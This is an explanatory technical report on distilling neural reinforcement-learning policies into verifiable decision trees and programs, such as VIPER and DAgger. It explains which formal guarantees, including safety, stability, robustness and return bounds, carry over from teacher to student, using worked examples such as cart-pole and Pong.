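# Distillation between verifiable programs and neural policies, and which guarantees survive it

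## Policies, distillation and what a guarantee consists of

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state an agent, such as a robot, game player or machine controller, can be in. The policy might be a neural network, a decision tree or a short computer program. Engineers can train a network to represent very complex behaviour, but proving facts about the result is slow and often impractical. Existing proof tools can check a small tree or program, but training one directly is hard. Researchers therefore copy behaviour from one form to the other, which is called distillation. A proof about the original does not automatically hold for the copy, so researchers must determine which proven properties carry over and which need to be proved again.

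A policy is verifiable if existing tools can check it in practice, and expressive if it is flexible enough to learn complex behaviour. In this report, expressive policies are always neural networks.

### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each transition. A standard example is cart-pole, in which a pole is hinged to a cart. The state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), the action is a push to the left or right, and every step earns one point until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track.

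At each step, the policy receives the state and outputs an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. A run is one sequence of these steps from start to finish. The return of a run is its total reward, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Expected return is the average of this sum over the randomness in the starting state and the transitions. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return.

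*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that applying a fixed policy in every state turns the decision process into a Markov chain, which has random transitions but no choices left to make. Most of the properties worth proving are properties of that chain, so they depend on both the policy and the environment.

### Easy to check, easy to train

Each internal node of a decision tree typically compares one state variable with a threshold, and each leaf holds an action. Such a tree cuts the state space into boxes with a single action in each. *VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) builds a verifier on this fact. The verifier intersects the box of starting states with every leaf's box, propagates each piece through one step of the environment under that leaf's action, and repeats. A tree with L leaves cuts a box into at most L pieces, and the intersections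 are exact.

A neural network can have too many cases to check one by one. Its most common building block, the ReLU unit, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit thus has two modes, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear formula. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for these networks and showed that verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The solver still succeeded on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each.

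*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compares verification times for a decision tree and a neural network on the video game Pong. The test computes how far a state can shift before the policy's action changes. This took under 2.9 seconds per state for a 769-node tree. For a network, the Reluplex solver took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The gap is large, but *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) points out that tree and network verifiers are different pieces of software, so their times are hard to compare. That paper reports times only for networks and finds that verification time rises steeply with network size.

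Whether a policy is verifiable depends on whether a tool can check it, not on how simple it looks. According to *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), some questions about why a model gave one answer and not another can be answered in polynomial time for decision trees but are intractable for decision sets and decision lists, which look simpler.

Trees are harder to train directly than networks. Small changes to a network's weights change its output gradually, so training can improve it step by step, whereas moving a threshold or adding a branch changes a tree's behaviour abruptly. Bastani and colleagues found that a tree of three nodes earns the maximum return of 200 on cart-pole, but an older method that trains tree policies without a network to copy reached only 104.3 after 200,000 runs. Direct training has since improved. König and colleagues start from trees that were trained by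 a newer method, SYMPOL, and earn near-maximal return on cart-pole. Larger problems remain difficult for small policies of any form. In the experiments of Kohler and colleagues, none of the compact students solved the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 variables.

### Distillation

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines distillation formally. Given a source model f, a class G of permitted target models and a distribution D over inputs, distillation is the problem of finding a g in G for which the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x), with x drawn from D, is small. One minus this probability is the agreement rate. For policies, f is the teacher, g is the student and the inputs are states. Unlike someone learning from a fixed set of labelled examples, the distiller has the whole teacher and can inspect its weights or query it on any input. Distillation goes back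 to a 2006 method called model compression, which replaced a large ensemble of models with a single small one.

For policies, the distribution D depends on which policy is acting. The simplest distillation method is to run the teacher, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit the student to those pairs. But one mistake may take the student to a state the teacher never visited, where it has no training data. The usual remedy is to run the student, record the states it reaches, label them with the actions the teacher would take there, add them to the data and fit again. Kohler and colleagues found that this clearly outperformed the simplest method on the simulated robots they tested.

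Transfer can go from network to program, which is called extraction, or from program to network, when a network learns to imitate an already verified controller. Some systems keep both and let the verified program override the network.

### The five parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about a controller has five parts: a policy, a model of its environment, a set of starting states, a property, and the evidence that the property holds. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) includes the first four in a common form of the verification problem: for all initial states in a given set, a given controller operating in a given environment produces runs that satisfy a specification. "This controller is safe" can't be proved until those four are specified. The evidence also has to be stated, since a proof and a thousand successful test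 runs support very different conclusions.

Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network to play a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must meet a bouncing ball. They extracted a 31-node decision tree that also played perfectly, then tried to prove that the tree never loses. The proof failed because the solver found a counterexample: when the ball starts near one side of the screen, the paddle jitters back and forth and can miss it.

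| Part | In the toy Pong claim | What a change does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The extracted 31-node tree | With one more node at the top, giving a safer action in the faulty region, the claim is provable |
| Environment model | No friction, perfect bounces, a paddle 8 units long | With a paddle 9 units long, the original tree never loses |
| Starting states | Ball in the upper half of the screen, vertical speed at least 1 | Leaving out starts near the edge would give a weaker claim, which needs its own check |
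| Property | The ball never reaches the bottom where the paddle is absent | "Earns full reward in sampled games" was true of the faulty tree |
| Evidence | An exhaustive check by a solver | Sampled games gave no sign of the failure |

The proof for the repaired versions covers play of unlimited length. The screen is 20 units high and the ball always moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so the proof only has to show that every start leads back to the upper half within 40 steps. From there the same argument applies again.

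Many proofs cover only a fixed number of steps, and that number is part of the property proved. Bastani and colleagues proved their cart-pole tree safe for ten steps. König and colleagues extracted new trees by the same method and confirmed that the three they examined were safe for ten steps. One of these, a tree of depth 10, fails before step 200 from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state.

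A guarantee can shrink just as much when the proof covers only some starting positions. In the mountain-car task, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. König and colleagues report that earlier proofs covered only 15–30% of the permitted starting positions. Their own initial trees provably reached the goal within 200 steps from an average of 55.7% of the starting regions. They then trained further on the starts for which the proof had failed, and 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof for every starting position.

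Distillation replaces the policy by definition, and the replacement can introduce new faults. The network behind the toy Pong tree did not lose from the starting state where the tree lost, though Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether it loses from others. Often the model of the environment changes too. In full Atari Pong, the teacher network works from screen images, while the student tree works from seven numbers extracted from them. The ten-step cart-pole proof uses a linear approximation of the true equations of motion. When both the policy and the model change, a proof about the student does not directly cover the original network in its original environment.

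### Kinds of property

Expected return is an average, so it can be high even if a policy occasionally fails disastrously. Cart-pole is a clear example because its reward fully covers safety, since a policy stops earning points when the pole falls. König and colleagues selected six tree policies that earned at least 490 of a possible 500 points. They could not verify any of them for 200 steps, and could verify one for only 27. Some of these failures to verify might be false alarms from a cautious verifier, but they found actual failing runs for two of the trees.

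Other claims bound a probability, such as the chance of a collision. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports 0.3% for one distilled tree. The depth-10 cart-pole tree fails in an estimated 12 of 100 million starts, so it would meet a limit of one failure in a million but still violates the claim that the pole never falls.

That last claim means that on every run, from any starting state s₀ in the set S₀, the state sₜ lies in the safe set at every step t up to the horizon n. One counterexample refutes it, whereas no single run can refute a claim about an average. "Never enter an unsafe state" is a safety property, and *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) defines such properties by the fact that any violation happens within a finite time. "Eventually reach the goal", with no deadline,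 is a liveness property, which no finite part of a run can refute. The two need different proofs. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) pairs safety with invariants, which are facts that remain true at every step, and liveness with more complex techniques such as ranking functions, which are quantities that keep falling but cannot fall for ever. If there is a deadline, as in the mountain-car proofs, a tool can follow runs to the last step and check that they reach the goal.

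In control theory, a system is stable if it converges to a target from every state in some region around it. Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole network and the tree extracted from it both earned the full 200 points, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. To extract a tree they could prove stable, they had to switch to another teacher, a controller computed from the equations of motion. The proof holds for a polynomial approximation of the physics, and the proven region includes all states whose four coordinates are each within 0.03 of the target.

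A policy is ε-robust at a state if it chooses the same action at every state whose coordinates each differ from that state's by at most ε. For the Atari Pong tree, the largest such ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 across five random states. The definition doesn't involve an environment model, so robustness can be checked even when the dynamics are unknown. But it is a weak property, because a robust action can still be wrong. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) also warns that a policy robust at every single step may still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run.

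### Proof tools

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a formula of logic and arithmetic true. To prove a property, one writes the policy, the model, the starting states and the negation of the property as one formula. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds. The solver Z3 settled each of the toy Pong questions in under five seconds.

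Probabilistic model checkers compute the probability of an event, or an expected value, by solving a system of equations over the states of a finite model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) lists PRISM and Storm among the mature tools. The number of states limits what they can check. In Volk and colleagues' model of a children's board game about picking fruit, a simplified version with two kinds of fruit has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500.

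Abstract interpretation tracks a whole set of states using a simple shape, such as a box, that is certain to contain every state the system could reach. If the shape never touches the unsafe region, the system is proved safe. If it does, the system may really be able to fail, or the shape may only include unsafe states that the system can't reach. The verifier of König and colleagues works this way. On cart-pole, each step typically adds an excess of at most 0.02% of a box's width, but the excess accumulates because a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf splits into an extra piece with a different action. Most of their cart-pole attempts ended because the verifier ran out of memory.

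The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and decreasing along every possible motion, like the energy of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. Finding one proves that the system converges, without simulating any runs. A related tool, the barrier function, proves that a system never crosses from safe states into unsafe ones. Networks can learn both kinds of function from data, but someone must then verify that the learned function meets its conditions across the whole region. Marzari and colleagues note that this brings back the scaling problems of network verification.

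## How often two policies agree, and what that implies

The simplest check on a student is to count how often it chooses the same action as its teacher. Many papers report this agreement rate, often called fidelity, as evidence that distillation worked. A high rate limits how much return the student can lose and how much more often it can fail than the teacher, but these limits are far weaker than a figure like 99% suggests. A claim about every starting state can fail for the student at any agreement rate below 100%.

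### Which states count

Let e be the disagreement rate, which is one minus the agreement rate, and let d be the distribution that supplies the states. For policies, d is usually a visitation distribution, which weights each state by how often a policy visits it. Over episodes of T steps, the weight of a state is the average, over the T steps, of the probability of being there. With a discount factor γ, later visits count for less, and the weight of a state s is

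d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one.

The agreement rate can depend heavily on d. Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 0 to 9, with a pit at cell 9, and episodes last ten steps. One episode in 1,000 starts in cell 8 and the rest start in cells 0 to 7. The teacher always walks left and then stays in cell 0. The student does the same except in cell 8, where it steps right into the pit. The teacher is in cell 8 only on the first of the ten steps in episodes that start there, so the two policies disagree on 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.01% of the teacher's states and agree on 99.99%. If d instead gave cells 0 to 8 equal weight, they would agree on 8 cells out of 9, or about 89%. If every episode started in cell 8, they would agree on 90% of the teacher's states.

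The disagreement rate also depends on whose runs supply the states. The teacher's visitation distribution gives no weight to states that only the student reaches, so a rate measured over it doesn't show how the student behaves after a mistake. Many teacher networks output a probability for each action and sample from those probabilities, while the student usually copies the most probable action. The teacher visits different states when it samples than when it always takes its most probable action, so *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) computes a separate disagreement rate for each case.

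Exact agreement is a useful measure only for discrete actions. Two policies that output a continuous value, such as a force or a steering angle, will almost never match exactly, so one has to bound the distance between their actions instead.

### Compounding error and DAgger

Plain imitation, also known as behaviour cloning, fits the student only to states from the teacher's runs. Suppose the student ends up disagreeing with the teacher in a share e of those states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

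cost of student ≤ cost of teacher + T²·e.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the student could make its first mistake. The other comes from the steps after that mistake, all of which the student may get wrong because it is in unfamiliar states.

Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which this quadratic growth occurs. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. During training it always sees the correct previous item, but at run time it sees its own last prediction. For a training error rate of 1% and a sequence of 100 steps, the formula Ross and colleagues quote gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

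Their answer is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the remedy described earlier, in which the teacher labels the states that the student reaches. The first round uses the teacher's runs, and each later round adds the latest student's runs to the data. At the end, the algorithm keeps the student that does best on a validation test.

In the early rounds, the teacher can also take some of the actions during data collection, because the first students make many mistakes and visit states that later students never will. Ross and colleagues found that letting the teacher act only in the first round often works best.

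If e is the disagreement rate on the student's own states, the bound becomes

cost of student ≤ cost of teacher + u·T·e,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. The proof hands control from teacher to student one step at a time. It compares a run in which the student acts for t steps before the teacher takes over with a run in which the student acts for t + 1 steps. The two differ in a single action, taken in a state that the student itself reached. If student and teacher agree there, the extra student step costs nothing, and otherwise it costs at most u. Adding up the T comparisons gives u·T·e.

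How much this helps depends on u. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only linearly with T. But Bastani and colleagues point out that in cart-pole one bad action can drop the pole and forfeit all later reward. In that case u grows in proportion to T, and the bound is quadratic again. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a 2020 result that imitation can't avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the learner can query the teacher during training.

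DAgger's own guarantee has two more conditions. First, the training loss must be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped in the student's parameters. The loss for a decision tree isn't convex, so Bastani and colleagues call their tree version a heuristic. Second, the error in the guarantee is that of the best policy in the student class on all the collected states. If no small tree or program copies the teacher well on those states, more queries won't produce one.

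Garrido-Merchán tested the effect of the extra data on three control tasks. The students were ordered lists of rules that compare state variables with thresholds. On a simulated moon landing, students trained by plain imitation agreed with the teacher more often on held-out states as the thresholds became finer, but they still crashed, with returns between −467 and −240. With DAgger, the students' returns rose from −201 with the coarsest thresholds to 155 with the finest, compared with 221 for the teacher. DAgger also clearly helped on cart-pole, but it made almost no difference on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum in which small errors tend to correct themselves.

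### When plain imitation is enough

Later work has narrowed the case against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trained the student with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the teacher's recorded action, instead of counting mismatches. Suppose the teacher is deterministic and the student class contains an exact copy of it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lost return is then at most

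8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward an episode can give, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of recorded teacher runs. The episode length doesn't appear in this formula, although R may grow with it. The size of the class doesn't grow with it either, provided that the policies use the same rule at every step, as nearly all practical ones do. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to remove the effect of episode length, longer episodes did not increase the loss.

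A small tree or short program usually can't copy its network exactly, so the older worry about compounding error still applies to distillation into verifiable forms. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that when the student class could not represent the teacher, the loss from plain imitation grew strongly with episode length, and that the growth was weaker with DAgger. The paper compares this with the results of Foster and colleagues and suggests that the mismatch between teacher and class may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data.

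Noise in the teacher's actions is another exception. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that any method that learns only from a noisy teacher's own runs can do exponentially worse as episodes get longer. Its remedy, like DAgger, is to train on the states the student visits.

### The performance-difference identity

The bounds so far treat every disagreement alike, although some have no effect on the return and others are disastrous. An exact formula for the difference in return accounts for the effect of each disagreement, but it requires three definitions. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when following the policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once in s and then following π. The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the change in expected return from replacing π's choice in s with a for a single step.

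Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any two policies π and π′ with expected returns J(π) and J(π′),

J(π) − J(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π′(s, a)],

where s comes from the visitation distribution of π and a is the action of π in s. The difference in return is thus an average of single-step advantages, with the states taken from one policy and the values from the other.

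It holds because the value terms cancel along a run of π. At each step, the advantage under π′ of the action taken is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and V is the value under π′. In the discounted sum of these expressions over the run, every value term except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore the return of the run minus the value under π′ of the starting state, which on average is J(π) − J(π′).

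For undiscounted episodes of T steps, T replaces 1/(1 − γ). In the corridor, suppose every step outside the pit earns one point, so the teacher earns 10. From cell 8, the student earns 1 point before it falls, but it would earn 10 if it stepped left once, so the advantage of the teacher's action there is 9. Cell 8 makes up 0.0001 of the teacher's states, and 10 × 0.0001 × 9 = 0.009. This equals the difference in average return, since the student loses 9 points in one episode out of 1,000.

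Either policy can supply the states. Bastani and colleagues use the version with the student's states and the teacher's values, and constructed an environment in which ranking two students by agreement puts them in the wrong order. One instance is a row of 199 cells numbered −99 to 99, with a start in cell 0 and a limit of 300 steps. A door in cell −98 leads down to a reward of 300 points. Cell 99, at the far right, gives a reward of 300 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. There are no other rewards, and the episode ends at either reward or at the far left. The teacher walks left to the door, goes down and earns 300.

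| Student | Agreement on its own states | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 99% (wrong only in cell −98) | 0 |
| Always goes right | 1% (right only in cell 99) | 300 − α |

The student that always goes left walks past the door, and this one error loses all 300 points. The student that always goes right makes 99 errors before it reaches cell 99. The first 98 lose nothing, because a teacher that took over after any of them could still turn round and reach the door in time. The last error, the step into cell 99, loses α. Bastani and colleagues use this example to argue that a student should be trained hardest on critical states, where a wrong action loses many points.

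### The worst-case return loss

Someone who knows only the disagreement rate has to assume the worst about each disagreement. Let Rmax be the largest size of a single reward, positive or negative. Take the teacher to be deterministic, and apply the identity with the teacher's states and the student's values. Where student and teacher agree, the teacher's action is the student's own, and its advantage is zero. Where they disagree, the advantage is a difference between two values, each of which lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so it is at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). Disagreements make up a share e of the teacher's states, which gives

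J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · e · 2Rmax/(1 − γ) = 2Rmax·e/(1 − γ)².

With Rmax = 1, γ = 0.99 and e = 1%, the bound is 2 × 0.01/0.0001 = 200. Every return in such an environment lies between −100 and 100, so no two policies can differ by more than 200, and an agreement rate of 99% therefore guarantees nothing about return. The bound is informative only when e is below 1 − γ. To guarantee a loss of at most 2 points, or 1% of the possible range, the student would need to agree with the teacher on 99.99% of the teacher's states.

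Garrido-Merchán notes that no bound based on disagreement alone can avoid the squared factor in general. For a network that picks its actions at random, there is another term, because the bound compares the student with a version of the network that always takes the most probable action, and that version may earn more or less reward than the network itself.

### The advantage-gap certificate

The worst-case bound is loose because it charges every disagreement the largest possible advantage. Garrido-Merchán keeps the actual advantages instead. Let D be the set of states where student and teacher disagree, d the teacher's visitation distribution, and a_T(s) the teacher's action in s. Then

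|J(teacher) − J(student)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s) · |A^student(s, a_T(s))|, summed over the states s in D.

A disagreement between two equally good actions now adds nothing to the bound. The test environment has 16,944 reachable states, and the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a second room. The students were short rule lists written as Prolog programs, with fifteen runs for each of two kinds of teacher. The figures below are averages over the middle half of the runs.

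| Teacher | Disagreement rate | Worst-case bound | Certificate | Actual difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Training cut short | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |

The discount factor was 0.99 and the largest reward 0.99, so no two policies could differ by more than 198 in return. Both worst-case bounds are well above that. For the fully trained teachers, the certificate was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700 and was below 1 in all fifteen runs. It matched the actual difference because the teacher's action was never better than the student's where they disagreed, so no terms of opposite sign cancelled. The 0.073 difference was a gain for the student. With the undertrained teachers, some disagreements helped the student and others hurt it, and the certificate was about twice the true difference. It was still below 1 in thirteen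 of the fifteen runs.

The certificate requires a finite environment with known transition probabilities and rewards, and a program must be able to list every reachable state. Calculating it means solving systems of linear equations with one unknown per state, and without shortcuts the work grows with the cube of the number of states. Garrido-Merchán considers this practical for roughly 10,000 to 100,000 states. In larger environments, one has to estimate the quantities from samples, and the result holds only with some level of confidence.

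With that much information, the same equations also give both returns exactly, so the certificate isn't needed to measure the gap between them. It is useful in practice because it breaks the gap down by state and shows which disagreements are worth fixing. If the disagreements fall on the states where they lose the most return, the certificate can be as large as the worst-case bound.

### From agreement to the probability of failure

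A similar argument applies to the chance of an accident. If a deterministic teacher and student start in the same state, and the environment uses the same random numbers for both, their runs are identical until they first choose different actions. So if the student fails and the teacher doesn't, they must have disagreed somewhere, and the first disagreement occurred in a state the teacher also reached.

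The chance that a teacher's run of T steps contains a disagreement is at most the sum of the chances at each step. That sum is T·e, with e measured on the teacher's states. Therefore

Pr(student fails within T steps) ≤ Pr(teacher fails within T steps) + T·e.

Foster and colleagues prove a closely related result, that the loss in return is at most R times the chance that the two policies differ anywhere in an episode. They also show that this chance is the same whichever policy is in control. So T·e also bounds the added risk when e is measured on the student's states. This is consistent with the quadratic bound on cost, because the chance of ever leaving the teacher's path is at most T·e, and after leaving it the student may incur cost for up to T steps.

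To keep the added risk under 1% over 200 steps, e must be below 0.01/200 = 0.00005, which means an agreement rate above 99.995%. At 99% agreement, T·e is 2, so the bound gives no information, because no probability exceeds 1. The bound can be far too pessimistic, because it counts every disagreement as an accident.

Counting runs is often easier than counting states. If 299 independent teacher runs contain no disagreement, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such runs contain one, so the student adds less than one percentage point to the risk. Engineers can do this with recordings of the teacher, without putting the student in control. Counting individual states as if they were independent would be a mistake, because neighbouring states in a run tend to be alike.

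The bound is exact in the corridor. With T = 10 and e = 0.0001, it allows an added risk of 0.1%, and the student falls in 0.1% of episodes, those that start in cell 8. A guarantee that fewer than 1% of episodes end in the pit therefore holds for both the teacher and the student. The teacher also has a stronger guarantee, that it is safe from every permitted start, and the student violates it. The student would still violate it if only one episode in a million started in cell 8, with an agreement rate of 99.99999%, or if cell 8 were a permitted start that never came up in testing, with a measured agreement of 100%.

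### Which properties an average can carry

An agreement rate is an average over states, and it can support claims that are also averages. The student's expected return is lower than the teacher's by at most 2Rmax·e/(1 − γ)². Its probability of failing within T steps is higher by at most T·e, and by the same argument, its probability of reaching a goal within T steps is lower by at most T·e. Each of these guarantees is weaker for the student than for the teacher, and may be too weak to be useful.

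Even these claims hold only for the environment and mix of starting states in which agreement was measured. If a new mix makes some states up to c times as common, the disagreement rate can be up to c times as high. Kakade and Langford's bounds include a similar ratio to account for the difference between the states where a policy was trained and those the best policy would visit. In the corridor, starting every episode in cell 8 makes that cell 1,000 times as common, and the student then falls every time.

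In runs without a time limit, T·e eventually passes 1 if disagreements keep occurring at a steady rate. At 99.995% agreement, this happens after 20,000 steps. A proof that the teacher never fails, however long it runs, then implies nothing about how likely the student is to fail in the long run.

Average agreement can't establish a claim about every state or every start, and most of what formal verification is used to prove is a claim of that kind. A single bad start breaks "never enters an unsafe state", as in the corridor. "Eventually reaches the goal" also fails if the student stands still in cell 8 instead of stepping right. Stability is a claim about every state in a region around the target, and a student can get stuck in a part of that region that the tests never reached. Robustness at a state depends on all the nearby states, most of which may never occur in any run.

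The exception is a student that matches the teacher in every state the teacher can reach from any permitted start. Its runs are then the same as the teacher's, so every property of those runs carries over, including safety and reaching the goal. Robustness may still differ, because it also depends on states that neither policy reaches. If the teacher can reach infinitely many states, establishing the match requires a proof that covers all of them or a translation method that produces an exact copy by construction, because no sample can include every state.

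## Decision trees extracted from neural policies

An agreement rate weights all mistakes equally, regardless of how much reward they lose. Bastani and colleagues therefore designed VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction), which extracts a decision tree from a neural network and gives the most weight in training to states where a wrong action would lose the most reward. Much of the later work on extracted trees builds on VIPER or compares against it.

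### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER needs a trained network, an environment to run policies in, and the network's action values Q(s, a). It repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Run the latest tree and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network runs instead.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add these pairs to the ones from earlier rounds.
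3. Draw a new training set from all the pairs, with each state's chance of selection proportional to its weight w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the network's own value in s, so w(s) is the return lost if the tree takes the worst possible action once and the network then takes over.
4. Fit a tree to the new training set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one threshold at a time and picks the one that best separates the actions.

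Steps 1 and 2 are DAgger, and VIPER adds step 3. A state with ten times the weight appears about ten times as often in the training set, so an error there counts about ten times as much when CART fits the tree. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten runs each.

When a network outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of the action value Q. Suppose a cart-pole network pushes left with probability 0.99 in one state and 0.6 in another. The weights are log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 and log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the first state is about 11 times as likely to enter the training set. These weights measure how sure the network is, which may differ from how much reward is at stake. The toy Pong network and the first cart-pole network both output only probabilities.

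### The Q-DAgger theorem

The theory behind VIPER concerns a more general algorithm, Q-DAgger, which can train any kind of student. Its starting point is the loss

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)),

the return lost when the student π acts once in s and the teacher then takes over. By the performance-difference identity, the average of this loss over the student's own states, multiplied by the episode length T, is exactly the teacher's return minus the student's.

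That loss is hard to minimise directly. Q-DAgger therefore minimises w(s) · g(s, π), where g is a convex function that is at least 1 when student and teacher disagree and at least 0 otherwise. Let ε be the average of this training loss over the states from all N rounds, for the student in the permitted class that makes it smallest. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the N students then satisfies

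return of student ≥ return of teacher − T·ε − Õ(1),

provided that N is of the order of w²T² · log(1/δ), where w is the largest possible loss at one state. The last term, Õ(1), grows at most logarithmically. DAgger's bound has u·T·e in place of T·ε, so it charges every disagreement the price u of the worst mistake anywhere. In Q-DAgger, each disagreement costs only what is at stake in its own state. A student that is accurate in the critical states thus loses an amount that grows only linearly with T, even in a task like cart-pole.

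The theorem doesn't cover the trees that VIPER produces, because the theorem inherits DAgger's requirement of a convex loss, and the loss in tree fitting isn't convex. CART also picks one split at a time, so it may miss the best tree in the class, which is the one that defines ε. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect good results from VIPER but doesn't prove that they will occur. Even where it applies, it bounds only the expected return.

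The weights also differ from the exact loss because w(s) is always computed from the worst action, while the exact loss depends on the action the student takes. In the earlier example of a row of cells with a door, the agent can also try to go down where there is no door, which ends the episode with no points. The worst action therefore loses all 300 points in every cell between the door and the last step to the right, so all these cells get the same weight. The weighted error count is still lower for the student that walks past the door, although the exact loss ranks the two students correctly.

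### What the experiments measured and what they proved

| Task | Extracted tree | Network's average return | Tree's average return | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 (the maximum) | 21 | How far each of five states can shift before the action changes |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | 250 (the maximum) | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | 200 (the maximum) | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps under linearised physics |
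| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 | Nothing |

Bastani and colleagues measured the tree's returns in new runs rather than inferring them from the network's, and they carried out every proof on the tree itself.

Atari Pong gives the clearest evidence that the weights help. To break even against the game's built-in opponent, VIPER needed a tree with 31 nodes and DAgger needed one with 127. For a return of 20, the figures were 127 and 3,459, and for a perfect 21 they were 769 and 7,967. The smaller tree is also quicker to check. Computing robustness at one state took 36 to 40 seconds for the perfect DAgger tree and under 3 seconds for the VIPER tree. Robustness was the only property that could be checked, because there was no model of how the game moves from one state to the next. The perfect scores are therefore test results, and neither tree has been proved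 to win.

Bastani and colleagues compared verification times for the tree with those of the network solver Reluplex. They could not time Reluplex on the Pong teacher, which reads screen images, so they trained a separate network on the tree's seven inputs. Reluplex located the nearest change of action to within 0.1, and the tree method to within 0.00001. The times show how far apart the two approaches were in 2018, but network verifiers have improved since.

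In toy Pong, the physics and the tree both divide the state space into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. An SMT solver can therefore handle each step as a list of cases, and 40 copies of the list describe the whole period the proof must cover. The network did not lose from the starting state where the tree lost, so the extraction introduced the fault in at least that case. Bastani and colleagues devised both repairs, the extra node and the longer paddle, by examining the counterexample by hand, and each repaired version needed a new solver run.

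The cart-pole proof took 1.5 seconds. It covers every start in which all four coordinates are within 0.05 of zero, but only the first ten steps of a 200-step episode. Bastani and colleagues suggest looking for an inductive invariant to get a proof that covers any number of steps, as in toy Pong. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every start and no unsafe state, and that the policy never leaves. They also suggest replacing the linear approximation with upper and lower bounds on the true physics.

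The tree extracted for half-cheetah kept about 96% of the network's return but needed more than twelve times as many nodes as the Pong tree. The paper does not verify any properties of this tree.

### Stability needed a different teacher

Neither the cart-pole network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, although both achieved the maximum score. Copying the network more closely would not have made the tree stable, because an exact copy of an unstable policy is also unstable.

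Bastani and colleagues therefore switched to a teacher from control theory. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) treats the physics as linear, assigns a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the target, and computes the control that minimises the total penalty. The result is a linear formula for the force. Their teacher was an iterative version, which repeats the calculation along a predicted path. They used 50-step paths and three repetitions. Because this can be slow, they used a single LQR formula wherever every coordinate was within 0.05 of the target.

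The extracted tree has three nodes, and each of its two leaves holds a linear formula for the force instead of a fixed push. It also earned 200 points. The teacher has a stability guarantee for the linear approximation of the physics, but that guarantee doesn't carry over to a tree that only approximates the teacher, so the tree needed its own proof.

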